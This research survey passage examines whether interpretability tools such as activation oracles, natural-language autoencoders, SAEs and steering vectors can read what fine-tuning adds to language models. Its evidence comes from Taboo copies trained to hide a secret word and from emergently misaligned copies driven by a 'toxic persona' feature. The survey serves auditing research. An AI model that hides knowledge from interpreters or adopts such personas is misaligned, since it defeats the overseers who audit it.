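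The two accounts also disagree about whether a test for representation needs a criterion for misrepresentation. Harding adds one, arguing that correct representation should help explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything alone, so the criterion is unnecessary.

This dispute affects how interpreters are scored. Suppose the copy learned the biographies badly and, judging by its answers, learned that Maria Silva likes sushi when her biography names a different food. An interpreter that answers "sushi" has read the copy correctly, but a score based on the biographies counts the answer as wrong. Mutual information can't settle whether the answer is right. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing glasses that flip the image. The wearer's visual system carries as much information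 about where things are as anyone else's, but the wearer still reaches in the wrong direction.

What an interpreter reports can differ from what the model uses. An interpreter may report a trace that has no effect on the copy's behavior. The copy may also rely on information that no available interpreter can describe.

### An oracle that fails to report a word it has received

Bersia and Gaintseva used Taboo to test the gap between usable and reported information. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, four for each of the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". For each word, two copies learned to give hints and two learned to refuse requests for the word. Within each pair, one copy trained only on Taboo data and the other on an even mix of Taboo data and ordinary chat.

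The oracles differed only in which model supplied their training activations. The base oracle was trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, an own-word oracle on those from a copy with the same secret word as the tested copy, and a cross-word oracle on those from a copy with a different secret word.

Every oracle received activations from layer 18, taken over the copy's reply, along with the question from the original Taboo test. The researchers varied how the reply came about. They asked the copy for a hint, demanded the word, told it to think of the word silently, or asked about something unrelated. In a fifth setting, they supplied a fixed neutral reply such as "I understand." These are the rates of exact answers for the hint-giving copies that trained only on Taboo data, averaged over the five words:

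| Setting | Base oracle | Cross-word oracles | Own-word oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Silent thinking | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bersia and Gaintseva present 94, 71 and 35 percent as averages over all settings, but their detailed results give these figures for hints alone.

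The base oracle's success shows that a model of this design can read the word from the activations. The own-word oracle gets the same activations but usually does not report the word. Bersia and Gaintseva describe this as a blind spot for one particular word. The first three rows support that description, because cross-word oracles lose much less accuracy there. But with a fixed neutral reply, cross-word oracles fail almost as badly, so the blind spot is not confined to the word hidden during training. Perhaps all Taboo copies share some traces of their training, and an oracle trained on any of them learns to disregard those traces. In the other settings, the oracle could still use clues in the reply.

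A copy that hides both "leaf" and "moon" provides a cleaner comparison, because every oracle reads the same activations. When this copy gave hints, the average probabilities were:

| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on a "leaf" copy | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on a "moon" copy | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Every oracle reads "moon" more easily than "leaf", so only the change from the base oracle is informative. Training an oracle on a "leaf" copy reduced the probability of "leaf" by about four fifths and that of "moon" by a quarter. Training on a "moon" copy more than halved the probability of "moon" and slightly raised that of "leaf". Here the probability did fall mainly for the word in the training copy.

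The researchers trained linear probes on the own-word oracles' internal activations to test whether the word reaches these oracles. On hints, probes near the end of the oracle identified which of the five words the copy was hiding about 93 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent inside the base oracle and 20 percent by chance. With fixed neutral replies, the probes were right every time, although the own-word oracles almost never named the word.

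These probes may simply identify which copy produced an activation and give the word associated with it, since the same ten copies supplied both the training and test data. A probe that did this would work much like the lookup table for activations about arithmetic. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem for similar probes on the copies' own activations, which were at least 98 percent accurate even on replies to unrelated questions, where the oracles never found the word. A suitable control would assign the five words to the copies at random and check whether the probes learned those labels equally well. The researchers did find that probes trained on one kind of copy transferred to others, such as from hint-giving to refusing copies, which suggests that they detect more than individual copies. However, that test did not cover the activations inside the oracles, and the two kinds of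 copy share much of their training data.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that removed an oracle's LoRA correction from six layers at a time and left the rest in place. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the hidden word in all five own-word oracles, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "wave", it rose from 0.13 to about 0.37. Removing it from the first six layers reduced the probability almost to zero. The input was the same throughout, so the oracle had already received the information it needed for a better answer, and its training had changed the middle layers in a way that made it less likely to answer with the word. The experiment used only 20 hint prompts per word, so some of that information may have come from the wording of the hints.

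The oracle's confidence does not reveal the problem. On hints from the "leaf" copy, the own-word oracle gave its top answer a probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. For the refusing copies, oracles trained on copies were more confident in their answers than the base oracle in every setting.

The size of the effect depends strongly on how the copies were trained. When half of the training data was ordinary chat, exact answers on hints averaged 78 percent for the base oracle, 73 percent for cross-word oracles and 66 percent for own-word oracles. The gap between base and own-word oracles shrank from 59 points to 13. For refusing copies without the chat data, the three averages were 44, 39 and 37 percent. The study covers only one base model, one training recipe and five common nouns. It leaves open whether an oracle trained on the copy that learned about Maria Silva would become worse at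 reporting her favorite food, since that food is one fact among hundreds, while a Taboo word is relevant to nearly everything its copy learns.

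## First explanation: shared representational primitives

If fine-tuning changes only how strongly each concept is present in an activation, and not the direction that represents it, then an interpreter trained on the original model should also be able to interpret the fine-tuned model's activations, because it would already have learned every direction they use. Papers often call these directions features.

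### The claim in symbols

For a text x, the original model's activation is roughly a weighted sum:

h_orig(x) ≈ b + c₁(x)·d₁ + c₂(x)·d₂ + … + cₙ(x)·dₙ

Each d is the direction for one concept, such as "moon". The coefficient c in front of it is how strongly x brings that concept to mind, and b is a part that all activations have in common. The explanation claims that the fine-tuned copy's activation is a sum over the same directions with new coefficients c′, and that the interpreter answers "moon" when the coefficient on the "moon" direction is large, whichever model produced the activation. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the difference vector:

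Δ(x) ≈ (c′₁(x) − c₁(x))·d₁ + … + (c′ₙ(x) − cₙ(x))·dₙ

This vector is also a sum of familiar directions, which would explain why interpreters trained only on whole activations can sometimes read differences.

The claim is testable if only a few coefficients are large at a time and each direction stands for the same concept in both models. Without these conditions, it would be trivially true, because any vector with 4,096 entries is a weighted sum of any 4,096 independent directions. New coefficients could then describe the copy's activations no matter what fine-tuning had done.

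In a simpler and more extreme version of the claim, fine-tuning changes each coefficient by the same amount for every text, which is equivalent to adding one constant vector to all activations. Otherwise, fine-tuning changes the coefficients by amounts that depend on the text.

### A "moon" direction in a text about trains

Take a model with only three dimensions and these three concept directions:

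train = (1, 0, 0), night = (0, 1, 0), moon = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

"Moon" overlaps with "night". Some overlap is unavoidable in real models if they represent more concepts than they have dimensions. On the text "The night train departs at nine", the original model computes 3·train + 1·night = (3, 1, 0). A Taboo copy whose secret word is "moon" adds 1·moon to every activation, so it computes (3, 1.6, 0.8) on the same text. Suppose an interpreter scores each concept by the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

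| Vector | train | night | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Copy, (3, 1.6, 0.8) | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Difference, (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The original's score of 0.6 for "moon" is a false reading caused by its overlap with "night". In the copy, the score rises to 1.6, but "train" still has the highest score. In the difference vector, "moon" scores highest. An oracle that scales all its inputs to the same length would also amplify the difference vector about 3.5 times relative to the copy's activation, making "moon" even more prominent.

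Fine-tuning could instead have added a new direction for the secret, such as (0, −0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to both "moon" and "train". The copy would then compute (3, 0.2, 0.6), and the score for "moon" would be 0.6, as in the original. Fine-tuning also changes the copy's later layers, which could learn to give hints about the moon whenever the new direction appears. An interpreter trained on the original would not detect anything about the moon. When such an interpreter does name the secret, at least part of what fine-tuning added probably lies along a direction the original model already used.

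### Traces in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for constant additions in 33 fine-tuned copies of seven models. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the rest included Taboo copies and copies trained on harmful advice. The researchers ran each copy and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and subtracted the original's activations from the copy's, halfway through the layers. They then averaged these differences across samples at each of the first five token positions. Averaging cancels changes that vary from text to text and keeps any that are constant.

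They then used Patchscopes, the untrained patching method, to turn each average into a list of likely tokens. At the best position, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the type of copy. For a copy trained on risky financial advice, the top token was "stocks", and "options" and "investments" ranked close to it. Another copy had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and its list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

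The copies also use these added vectors. Minder and colleagues took three models that had learned false facts, and replaced each activation's component along the average difference with the original model's component. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Replacing the component along randomly chosen differences had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the constant addition is a form of overfitting. When every training text is about baking cakes, for example, a copy can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time.

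They also steered the copies by adding the average difference to their activations as they wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the finance copy wrote about high-growth stocks instead. However, this does not show that the direction existed before fine-tuning, since fine-tuning had also changed the layers that respond to it. A better test is to add the same difference to the original model's activations.

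### Adding the vector to the original model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for models that draw conclusions from facts scattered across their fine-tuning data. In one task, a model learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and then has to name the city. In another, it learns to always choose the safe option in many scenarios, with no option labelled as safe, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

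For each task, the researchers trained a LoRA correction on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. They compared the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along a single line, even though the correction had rank 64 and could have added vectors in many different directions. For the model trained to be safe, the logit lens mapped this line to words such as "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for reduction in Chinese and Kannada.

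A single steering vector, trained from scratch and added to the otherwise unchanged original model, matched or outperformed the LoRA corrections on every task except one about hidden triggers. The original model must therefore already have been able to turn that vector into statements about risk or a city. Wang, Engels and colleagues hypothesize that the model already represented these concepts and that fine-tuning merely activated those representations.

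Their other results make it hard to equate the learned vector with a single concept direction. For hidden cities and functions, the obvious guess at the right vector is the activation for the real concept minus the activation for its code name. On the function task, the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with this guess. They also differed considerably between training runs, and outside the risk tasks the logit lens did not produce interpretable output for them.

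Low similarity does not rule out a shared concept direction. Suppose two training runs both find the concept direction with strength 1, but each also picks up an irrelevant component of length 3, and the two irrelevant components are perpendicular. The cosine between the two vectors is then

1 / (1² + 3²) = 0.1

Different vectors may also produce the same answers through different mechanisms. The original model would still supply all of these mechanisms, but there would be no single "Tokyo" direction for an interpreter to read.

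These findings come from correcting one layer, the one that worked best. Correcting all layers produced almost no correct conclusions on the hidden cities and functions. For those two tasks, the steering vector was also added only at the code name. This matters for copies that have learned about 100 invented people. One constant vector cannot encode a different food for each person, so the addition would have to depend on the name.

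A constant vector can still have effects that depend on the text. In the hidden-trigger task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger was present. Adding the same vector at the last token every time was enough to produce this behavior, apparently because it changed which earlier tokens the later layers attended to.

### Old features that fine-tuning turns up or down

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to test whether models reuse old directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The paper studied copies of GPT-4o trained on bad advice in a single domain, such as car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one such copy suggested robbing a bank. This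 spread from bad advice in one domain to harmful behavior in others is called emergent misalignment.

They proceeded in four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the middle-layer activations that some of GPT-4o's pre-training data produces.
2. Measure how strongly each of its 2.1 million features responds to 44 prompts, in the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
3. Take the 1,000 features with the largest average increase and steer the original GPT-4o with each.
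4. Keep those that cause the most misalignment, and steer the misaligned copies in the opposite direction.

The most effective of the ten remaining features represents a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the copies. The SAE learned its dictionary from pre-training text, so these directions existed before anyone trained the model on bad advice. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, concerns features with the opposite effect.

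*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To exclude changes that came only from the subject matter, it compared copies trained on harmful advice with copies trained on good advice in the same field. Between 7 and 27 percent of the features changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. This is what reweighting predicts, although 7 percent of a 131,000-feature dictionary is still more than 9,000 features.

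Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. Steering with randomly chosen features that had changed by similarly large amounts almost never produced coherent misalignment. However, the size of a feature's change did not predict how well it worked for steering, and most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to misalignment. An interpreter that reported only the largest changes might therefore leave out the one that matters for behavior.

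Using SAEs also biases the evidence toward this explanation. A dictionary learned from the original model can describe the fine-tuned copy only in terms of old directions. If fine-tuning created a new direction, the SAE would represent it with old features or leave it in the reconstruction error. These experiments show that fine-tuning reuses some old directions and that those directions affect behavior, but they can't rule out new ones.

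### Taboo secrets at tokens before the user's prompt

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether an NLA trained on whole activations of the original model can read difference vectors. They used 20 Taboo copies of each of four models and 20 neutral prompts, such as a request for a poem about rain in a desert town. The NLA wrote four descriptions of each difference vector, and the researchers counted a success if at least one contained the secret word.

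The NLA found the secret most often at tokens before the user's prompt. The best positions were the markers around the system prompt in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the markers that open the user's turn in Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-3-12B did worst overall, and its signal was concentrated at the word "a" in "You are a helpful assistant". Within the user's prompt, success rates for individual copies were more even but mostly below 30 percent. The assistant's turn was the least informative.

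At the early tokens, the copy has not processed a question, a hint or any other text related to the secret. Both models process the same fixed text, so the difference between their activations comes entirely from fine-tuning. The NLA was not trained on difference vectors or on activations from Taboo copies. If it still produces the right word, the simplest explanation is that fine-tuning added a component along a direction that the NLA already associates with that word.

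Success rates at these positions look more precise than they are. Later text can't affect earlier activations, so all 20 prompts give the same vector there. Each copy therefore provides only one independent case per position, and the NLA tends to find a copy's secret for all 20 prompts or for none.

Some hits are also coincidental. "Book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B copies hiding a different word, and "song" was another common false positive. Most other secret words appeared much more often in descriptions for the copies hiding them than for the other copies, so a general tendency to produce certain nouns does not explain the results.

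Some positions' difference vectors are more readable than others, which counts against the most extreme version of the explanation, that fine-tuning simply adds the same "moon" vector everywhere. If it did, they would all be equally readable. Positions that reveal the secret word also tend not to reveal words about the game, such as "hint" or "clue". Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that the descriptions are too short to include both concepts, but the copy may also activate the two concepts at different tokens.

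They then trained the NLAs further with reinforcement learning. The reward was the usual one for accurate reconstruction plus a bonus for naming the right word. Thirty percent of the training examples were difference vectors from six Taboo copies, and the rest came from word analogies. On seven copies with secret words that had not occurred in the Taboo training data, the share of descriptions that named the secret changed as follows:

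| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 35.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.9% | 10.0% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the NLA was trained on only two positions in the user's prompt but also improved at most other positions. Wrong secret words mostly appeared less than 2 percent of the time, although "snow" began to appear in the NLA's output for several copies with a different secret word. The test copies used new words, so the NLA could not have memorized them from the Taboo examples. It seems to have become better at reporting concepts it could already recognize in principle. In Gemma-3-12B, the improvement was mostly limited to words the NLA had sometimes found before, and detection rates that had been near zero stayed near zero.

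### What a reader can do with little or no training

If the interpreter inherits its knowledge of the directions from the target model, it should need little training to read them. A comparison by Blasi Núñez and colleagues fits this well. They tested several methods for identifying what three misaligned copies had been trained on and graded the answers from 1 to 5. Minder and colleagues' method, which involves no training, averaged 3.55. An Activation Oracle averaged 3.18, an NLA 2.67, and an agent that could only chat with the models 1.80.

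Untrained patching can also fail almost completely. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) computed activations for prompts such as "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, and subtracted the average activation to isolate each topic. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described these vectors without training for the task, its best description led to the right topic only about 1 percent of the time.

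They found that a very small correction, called an adapter, removes most of this difficulty. The language model stays as it is, and the adapter changes only the vector h on its way in:

f(h) = α·h + b

Here α is a single number and b is a single vector, so the adapter has 4,097 parameters for this model. The researchers trained it on vectors that already had descriptions. On topics held out of the training data, the adapter raised the success rate to 79.4 percent.

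This adapter can stretch or shrink a vector and shift all vectors by the same amount. It can't turn the "moon" direction into another direction or learn a separate meaning for each direction. Any knowledge of what the directions mean must therefore already be in the unchanged language model. For SAE features, the shift b alone accounts for about 85 percent of the best adapter's reduction in prediction error. Since b is the same for every input, it carries no information about the particular vector. Part of its effect may be to set the style and length of descriptions, so the 85 percent doesn't measure a share of the meaning.

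More flexible adapters had more room to learn their own mapping, and this hurt their results. The table compares adapters on new topics and on SAE features. For SAE features, the model writes new text from each description, and a text counts as a hit if it activates the feature.

| Adapter | Trained on | Hits on SAE features | Right topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.1% | 1.3% |
| Scale and shift | SAE features | 46.1% | 8.7% |
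| Scale and shift | Topics | 39.3% | 79.4% |
| Full matrix and shift | Topics | 22.1% | 93.7% |

The full matrix, which can map each direction to any other, performs best on the kind of vector it was trained on but worse than no adapter on the other kind. The simple adapter transfers because it preserves the original directions. But it transfers unevenly. Training it on SAE features raises the success rate on topics to only 8.7 percent, so having the original directions is not enough to describe every kind of vector well.

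### Reading another model's activations

If interpreters read directions that they share with the target model, an interpreter built from the target should do better than one built from another model family. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B as the target. It trains several models to describe the target's SAE features, then tests them on unseen features, whole activations, and differences between the activations of two similar prompts. If an interpreter's vectors have a different number of dimensions from the target's, the interpreter also learns a linear map from one space to the other.

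| Interpreter | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Target without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

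The scores for new features measure agreement with a reference description, while the scores in the other two columns measure how well a description predicts where in a text the vector is active. The maximum for each score is 100.

Qwen3-8B comes within six points of the target on new features, so a model from another family can learn to read the kind of vector it trains on. It fails to extend this skill to whole activations, where it scores less than half as high as the target and lower than a simple lookup that finds the most similar training feature and repeats its description. The target reads whole activations almost as well without training as with it, which suggests that it already had most of the ability to read them. The untrained score is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues tried five strengths for each vector and kept the best result.

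A lack of general ability does not explain the failure, since the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does even worse. In one version, however, the researchers first trained the linear map to turn the small model's activations into the large model's activations on the same text. This raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. An interpreter thus depends heavily on receiving input in the coordinates of its own activations, and a linear map can do much of the conversion.

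These results fit the shared-primitives explanation well but do not establish it. An interpreter that relied on a loose resemblance between new and old vectors would also do badly on vectors in unfamiliar coordinates.

### What shared weights prove

The public-weight oracles of Karvonen and colleagues are the original model plus a LoRA correction. Although an oracle was never trained on the copy's activations, its layers learned during pre-training to respond to the "moon" direction in every text where the moon was relevant. The oracle's own training mainly had to teach it to put into words what its layers already responded to.

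Transfer may therefore succeed only because the representations resemble those the oracle was trained on, so success does not show that the oracle learned a general method for decoding unfamiliar ones. A fairer test of generality would apply the oracle to a copy whose fine-tuning created concepts that the original model lacked.

Shared weights also do not explain where the secret comes from. The oracle can recognize "moon", but whatever leads it to mention the word has to come from the copy's activation. Shared weights do not guarantee a correct reading either, since the oracles trained on Taboo copies with the same secret word also had them and often failed to report the word.

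Li and colleagues call a model's advantage at explaining itself "privileged access". In their experiments, the advantage extends to close relatives. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B, explains the later model's whole activations about as well as that model does itself, with a score of 49.3. The advantage apparently comes from having a similar set of directions rather than from any special insight a model has into its own workings.

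### Does narrow fine-tuning exaggerate the effect?

Much of this evidence comes from copies trained on a single narrow subject, and Minder and colleagues warn that such copies may be misleading. When they trained copies on 40,000 documents that teach false facts, adding a tenth as much ordinary web text weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent that had relied on these traces no longer identified the subject on average. Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left few traces or none.

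Mixing in other text also made the copies learn the false facts less well, but in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B this effect was much smaller than the loss of readable traces. Those copies still retained much of the documents' content but no longer represented it constantly. The constant vector is therefore probably a side effect of narrow training and not the usual way a model stores a fact.

The objection is weaker against reweighting that depends on the text. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle could sometimes name the secrets of Taboo copies whose fine-tuning data was mostly ordinary chat. It was given activations from prompts that contained demands for the secret, where a copy would be expected to represent it. Minder and colleagues looked for traces of fine-tuning in random text, where a well-trained copy would not be expected to show them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes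 activations several times more on prompts about the game than on neutral ones.

There is also evidence that broad fine-tuning preserves directions even when it leaves no constant trace. One of Pepper and colleagues' SAEs came from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but its features still worked in the chat version. Li and colleagues found that the chat version read the base version's activations almost as well as the base version did. Neither result tests whether the directions survive training on trillions of additional tokens. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found their NLA unusable after that much training.

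### Concepts that are not single directions

The claim also assumes that each concept has its own direction, but researchers often find several where they might expect one. Vetter and colleagues identified three features in Gemma 2 9B that each caused a different kind of misalignment: megalomania, prescriptive views about gender, and calls for mass mobilization. Whether "misalignment" is one primitive or three depends partly on how finely an SAE divides the space. This splitting doesn't seriously weaken the explanation, because an interpreter can read three related directions as easily as one, as long as both models use them. But it does mean that whether two models "use the same directions" depends on the choice of SAE.

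Nonlinear representations would be a greater problem. In the earlier example with two entries, a and b, the food was pizza if they matched and sushi if they differed. Suppose fine-tuning changes Maria Silva's food from sushi to pizza by flipping b:

- When a is +1, b changes from −1 to +1, so the difference vector is (0, +2).
- When a is −1, b changes from +1 to −1, so the difference vector is (0, −2).

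If both cases are equally common, the average difference is (0, 0) even though the food changed every time, so Minder and colleagues' method would find nothing. A constant steering vector could not reproduce the change, because it would have to raise b in one case and lower it in the other. An interpreter could still read the new food from the whole activation, but only by combining a and b, not by recognizing a "pizza" direction.

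Steering vectors, average differences and SAEs are tools for finding directions, so they are likely to miss knowledge that takes another form. Their successes are good evidence that fine-tuning reuses directions for prominent concepts such as a Taboo word, caution or a toxic persona, but much weaker evidence about facts such as Maria Silva's favorite food.

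## Second explanation: compositional rules

The second explanation is that interpreters have rules that give the meaning of a combination from its parts and the way they fit together. Suppose an interpreter can identify the directions for "Maria Silva", "Ahmed Hassan", "pizza" and "sushi". Finding all four in a set of activations does not determine who likes what, so the interpreter also needs a rule for how they combine. If this explanation is right, such rules also work for combinations that never occurred in training, including those that fine-tuning creates.

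### Compositionality as a property of a map

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, defines compositionality for any function f that turns structured inputs into representations. If an input x consists of the parts x_a and x_b, then f is compositional when

f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b)

where * is a fixed way of combining two representations, such as addition. A network may satisfy this only roughly, so Andreas measures how close it comes. The method fixes * and a measure of distance, then searches for the part vectors that best reproduce the network's representations when combined by *. The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error, which is zero if the equation holds exactly.

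The error depends on the choice of *. In the earlier example, a layer multiplied two entries that were each +1 or −1, so the four possible products were +1, −1, −1 and +1. If * is addition, the best approximation is 0 for all four, which leaves an average squared error of 1, whereas multiplication gives an error of 0. Andreas also proves that if no two inputs have the same breakdown into parts, some * always gives zero error, because * could be a lookup table. A claim of compositionality therefore means little unless the researcher limits the possible rules in advance.

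Blasi Núñez and colleagues apply the idea to interpreters, which take activations as inputs and produce descriptions as outputs. An interpreter is compositional in this sense if an operation on the vectors produces the corresponding change in the description. The description of u + v should cover what u and v stand for, and the description of u − v should leave out what v stands for.

An interpreter can pass this test just by recognizing directions one at a time. In the earlier night train example, the score for "moon" in the difference vector was the copy's score minus the original's, because dot products always add and subtract this way. Compositionality under addition therefore adds little beyond shared primitives.

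### Adding concepts and binding them to roles

Addition runs into trouble as soon as it matters which concept plays which part. Take these three directions:

dog = (1, 0, 0), bites = (0, 1, 0), man = (0, 0, 1)

The sum for "dog bites man" is (1, 1, 1), and so is the sum for "man bites dog". Adding labels does not help. Let s be a vector that marks the biter and t a vector that marks the victim. Then

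(dog + s) + (man + t) = (man + s) + (dog + t)

The sum shows that there is a biter and a victim, but not which is which.

A model can avoid this by giving each role its own part of the vector. With four entries, for the dog as biter, the man as biter, the dog as victim and the man as victim, the two sentences become

dog bites man = (1, 0, 0, 1)
man bites dog = (0, 1, 1, 0)

Attaching a concept to a role or to another concept in this way is called binding. An interpreter could learn to read such vectors by treating "dog as biter" and "dog as victim" as two unrelated primitives. With 1,000 concepts and ten roles, it would have to learn 10,000 directions, and it could not read a concept in a role where it had never encountered it. Alternatively, it could learn that each role transforms every concept's vector in the same way:

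h = R_biter · dog + R_victim · man

Here each R is a matrix. An interpreter that had learned R_victim from other words could recognize a dog as the victim even if every dog in its training data was a biter. Compositional rules would therefore explain how an interpreter can read familiar concepts in unfamiliar roles, which shared primitives alone would not.

Each token's activation depends on all the tokens before it and on their order, so real activations are not plain sums of word vectors. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that a sum or average would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. To test how much an average loses, they split 500 ordinary words into two tokens each, such as "air" and "port", and tried to find the direction for the whole word. Averaging the directions for the two fragments led to the right word 23 to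 67 percent of the time, depending on the model. When they instead had each model process the fragments in order, followed by a fixed sentence about Paris, a weighted average of its activations on that sentence led to the right word at least 98 percent of the time. The models evidently do something more useful with the fragments than averaging them, but they may simply be recognizing familiar words such as "airport", which would not require a general rule.

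### Word arithmetic with an NLA

The most direct test of an interpreter's compositionality is an experiment with word analogies by Blasi Núñez and colleagues. In the analogy "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq", Iraq is the target, and an NLA should name it when given the vector

h(Greece) + h(Baghdad) − h(Athens)

The NLA's training included only single activations, never sums or differences of them.

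The researchers took 573 word pairs from a standard analogy dataset, covering 14 subjects such as capitals, currencies, family relations and past tenses. They combined pairs within each subject and dropped combinations that repeated a word, which left 30,176 analogies. They ran each of the 905 different words through the target model once and kept the activations at four positions: the word, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the role name after it, and the final newline. They then did the arithmetic separately at each position and had the NLA write four descriptions of each resulting vector.

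At the word itself, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions named the target, depending on the model. Of the two added words, the one from the target's own pair (Baghdad in the example) appeared in 45 to 78 percent of descriptions, and the other (Greece) in 27 to 34 percent. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

Two controls tested whether the NLA had inferred the target from one of the added words. The first included only descriptions that named neither added word, and 91 to 95 percent of these named the target. The second excluded every analogy in which the NLA named the target after reading its partner's activation alone, as when it mentions Iraq after reading the activation for Baghdad. Of the remaining descriptions, 77 to 82 percent still named the target.

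Results at later positions were much less consistent. The first number in each cell is the percentage of all descriptions that named the target, and the second is the percentage under the stricter control:

| Position | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 79.8 / 79.4 | 86.5 / 78.0 | 83.5 / 77.0 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| Start of assistant's turn | 53.7 / 46.1 | 73.5 / 39.8 | 84.3 / 70.1 | 92.9 / 88.5 |
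| Role name | 1.5 / 1.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Newline | 5.2 / 4.1 | 14.8 / 9.7 | 22.5 / 18.8 | 87.2 / 76.4 |

At the start of the assistant's turn, Gemma-3-12B's score falls by almost half under the control, so many of its correct answers there may come from association with a single word. At the role name, descriptions hardly mention any of the four words, which suggests that the activation there contains little information about the word. In Llama-3.3-70B, this information reappears one token later, presumably because the model retrieves it from earlier positions.

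### What a correct analogy can hide

An analogy can come out right even if the subtraction contributes nothing. Suppose each word's vector is the sum of a place and a type:

Greece = Greek + country
Athens = Greek + capital
Baghdad = Iraqi + capital

Greece + Baghdad − Athens then leaves Iraqi + country, which is Iraq. But Greece + Baghdad already contains both parts, along with Greek and capital. An interpreter might mention Iraq because that answer fits a vector about countries and Baghdad. The stricter control does not exclude this, since it rules out only association with Baghdad alone. A suitable baseline would add the first two words without subtracting the third, but Blasi Núñez and colleagues do not report one.

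They instead cite the near absence of the subtracted word, Athens. Athens and Greece are closely related, so Athens should appear too if the minus sign made no difference. This is reasonable evidence that subtraction has an effect, but the size of the effect is hard to judge without knowing how often a description of Greece + Baghdad would mention Athens.

The control based on descriptions that name neither added word has a different limitation, because it selects descriptions by their content. A short description that names Iraq has less room to name Greece and Baghdad as well. The 91 to 95 percent result shows that the NLA can reach the target without first writing down an added word, but it is weak evidence of how the NLA read the vector.

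The dataset is also less varied than 30,176 analogies might suggest. The analogies reuse the same 905 words, and about three fifths of them match cities with their countries or states. These relations are very regular, and the NLA has seen the place names many times because it started as a copy of the target model.

Even a perfect score would not show whether the composition takes place in the target model or in the interpreter. If the sum for Iraq is close to the target model's ordinary activation for "Iraq", the NLA only has to describe a familiar kind of vector. The regularity would then be in how the target model arranges its concepts, and the interpreter would not need to have learned any rule.

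The test also cannot detect binding. Addition gives the same result in any order, so "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to what?" and "Athens is to Baghdad as Greece is to what?" produce the same vector. An interpreter that answers "Iraq" to the first question must give the same range of answers to the second, even though the second describes a different relation.

### Reading differences between models

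A difference vector also comes from an operation on activations. One taken between a model and its fine-tuned copy is more demanding than an analogy because the two activations come from different models. Karvonen and colleagues gave an Activation Oracle such vectors in a misalignment audit. They trained six copies, three of Qwen3-8B and three of Gemma-2-9B, each on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, or bad medical advice. Half of each copy's training data was ordinary chat.

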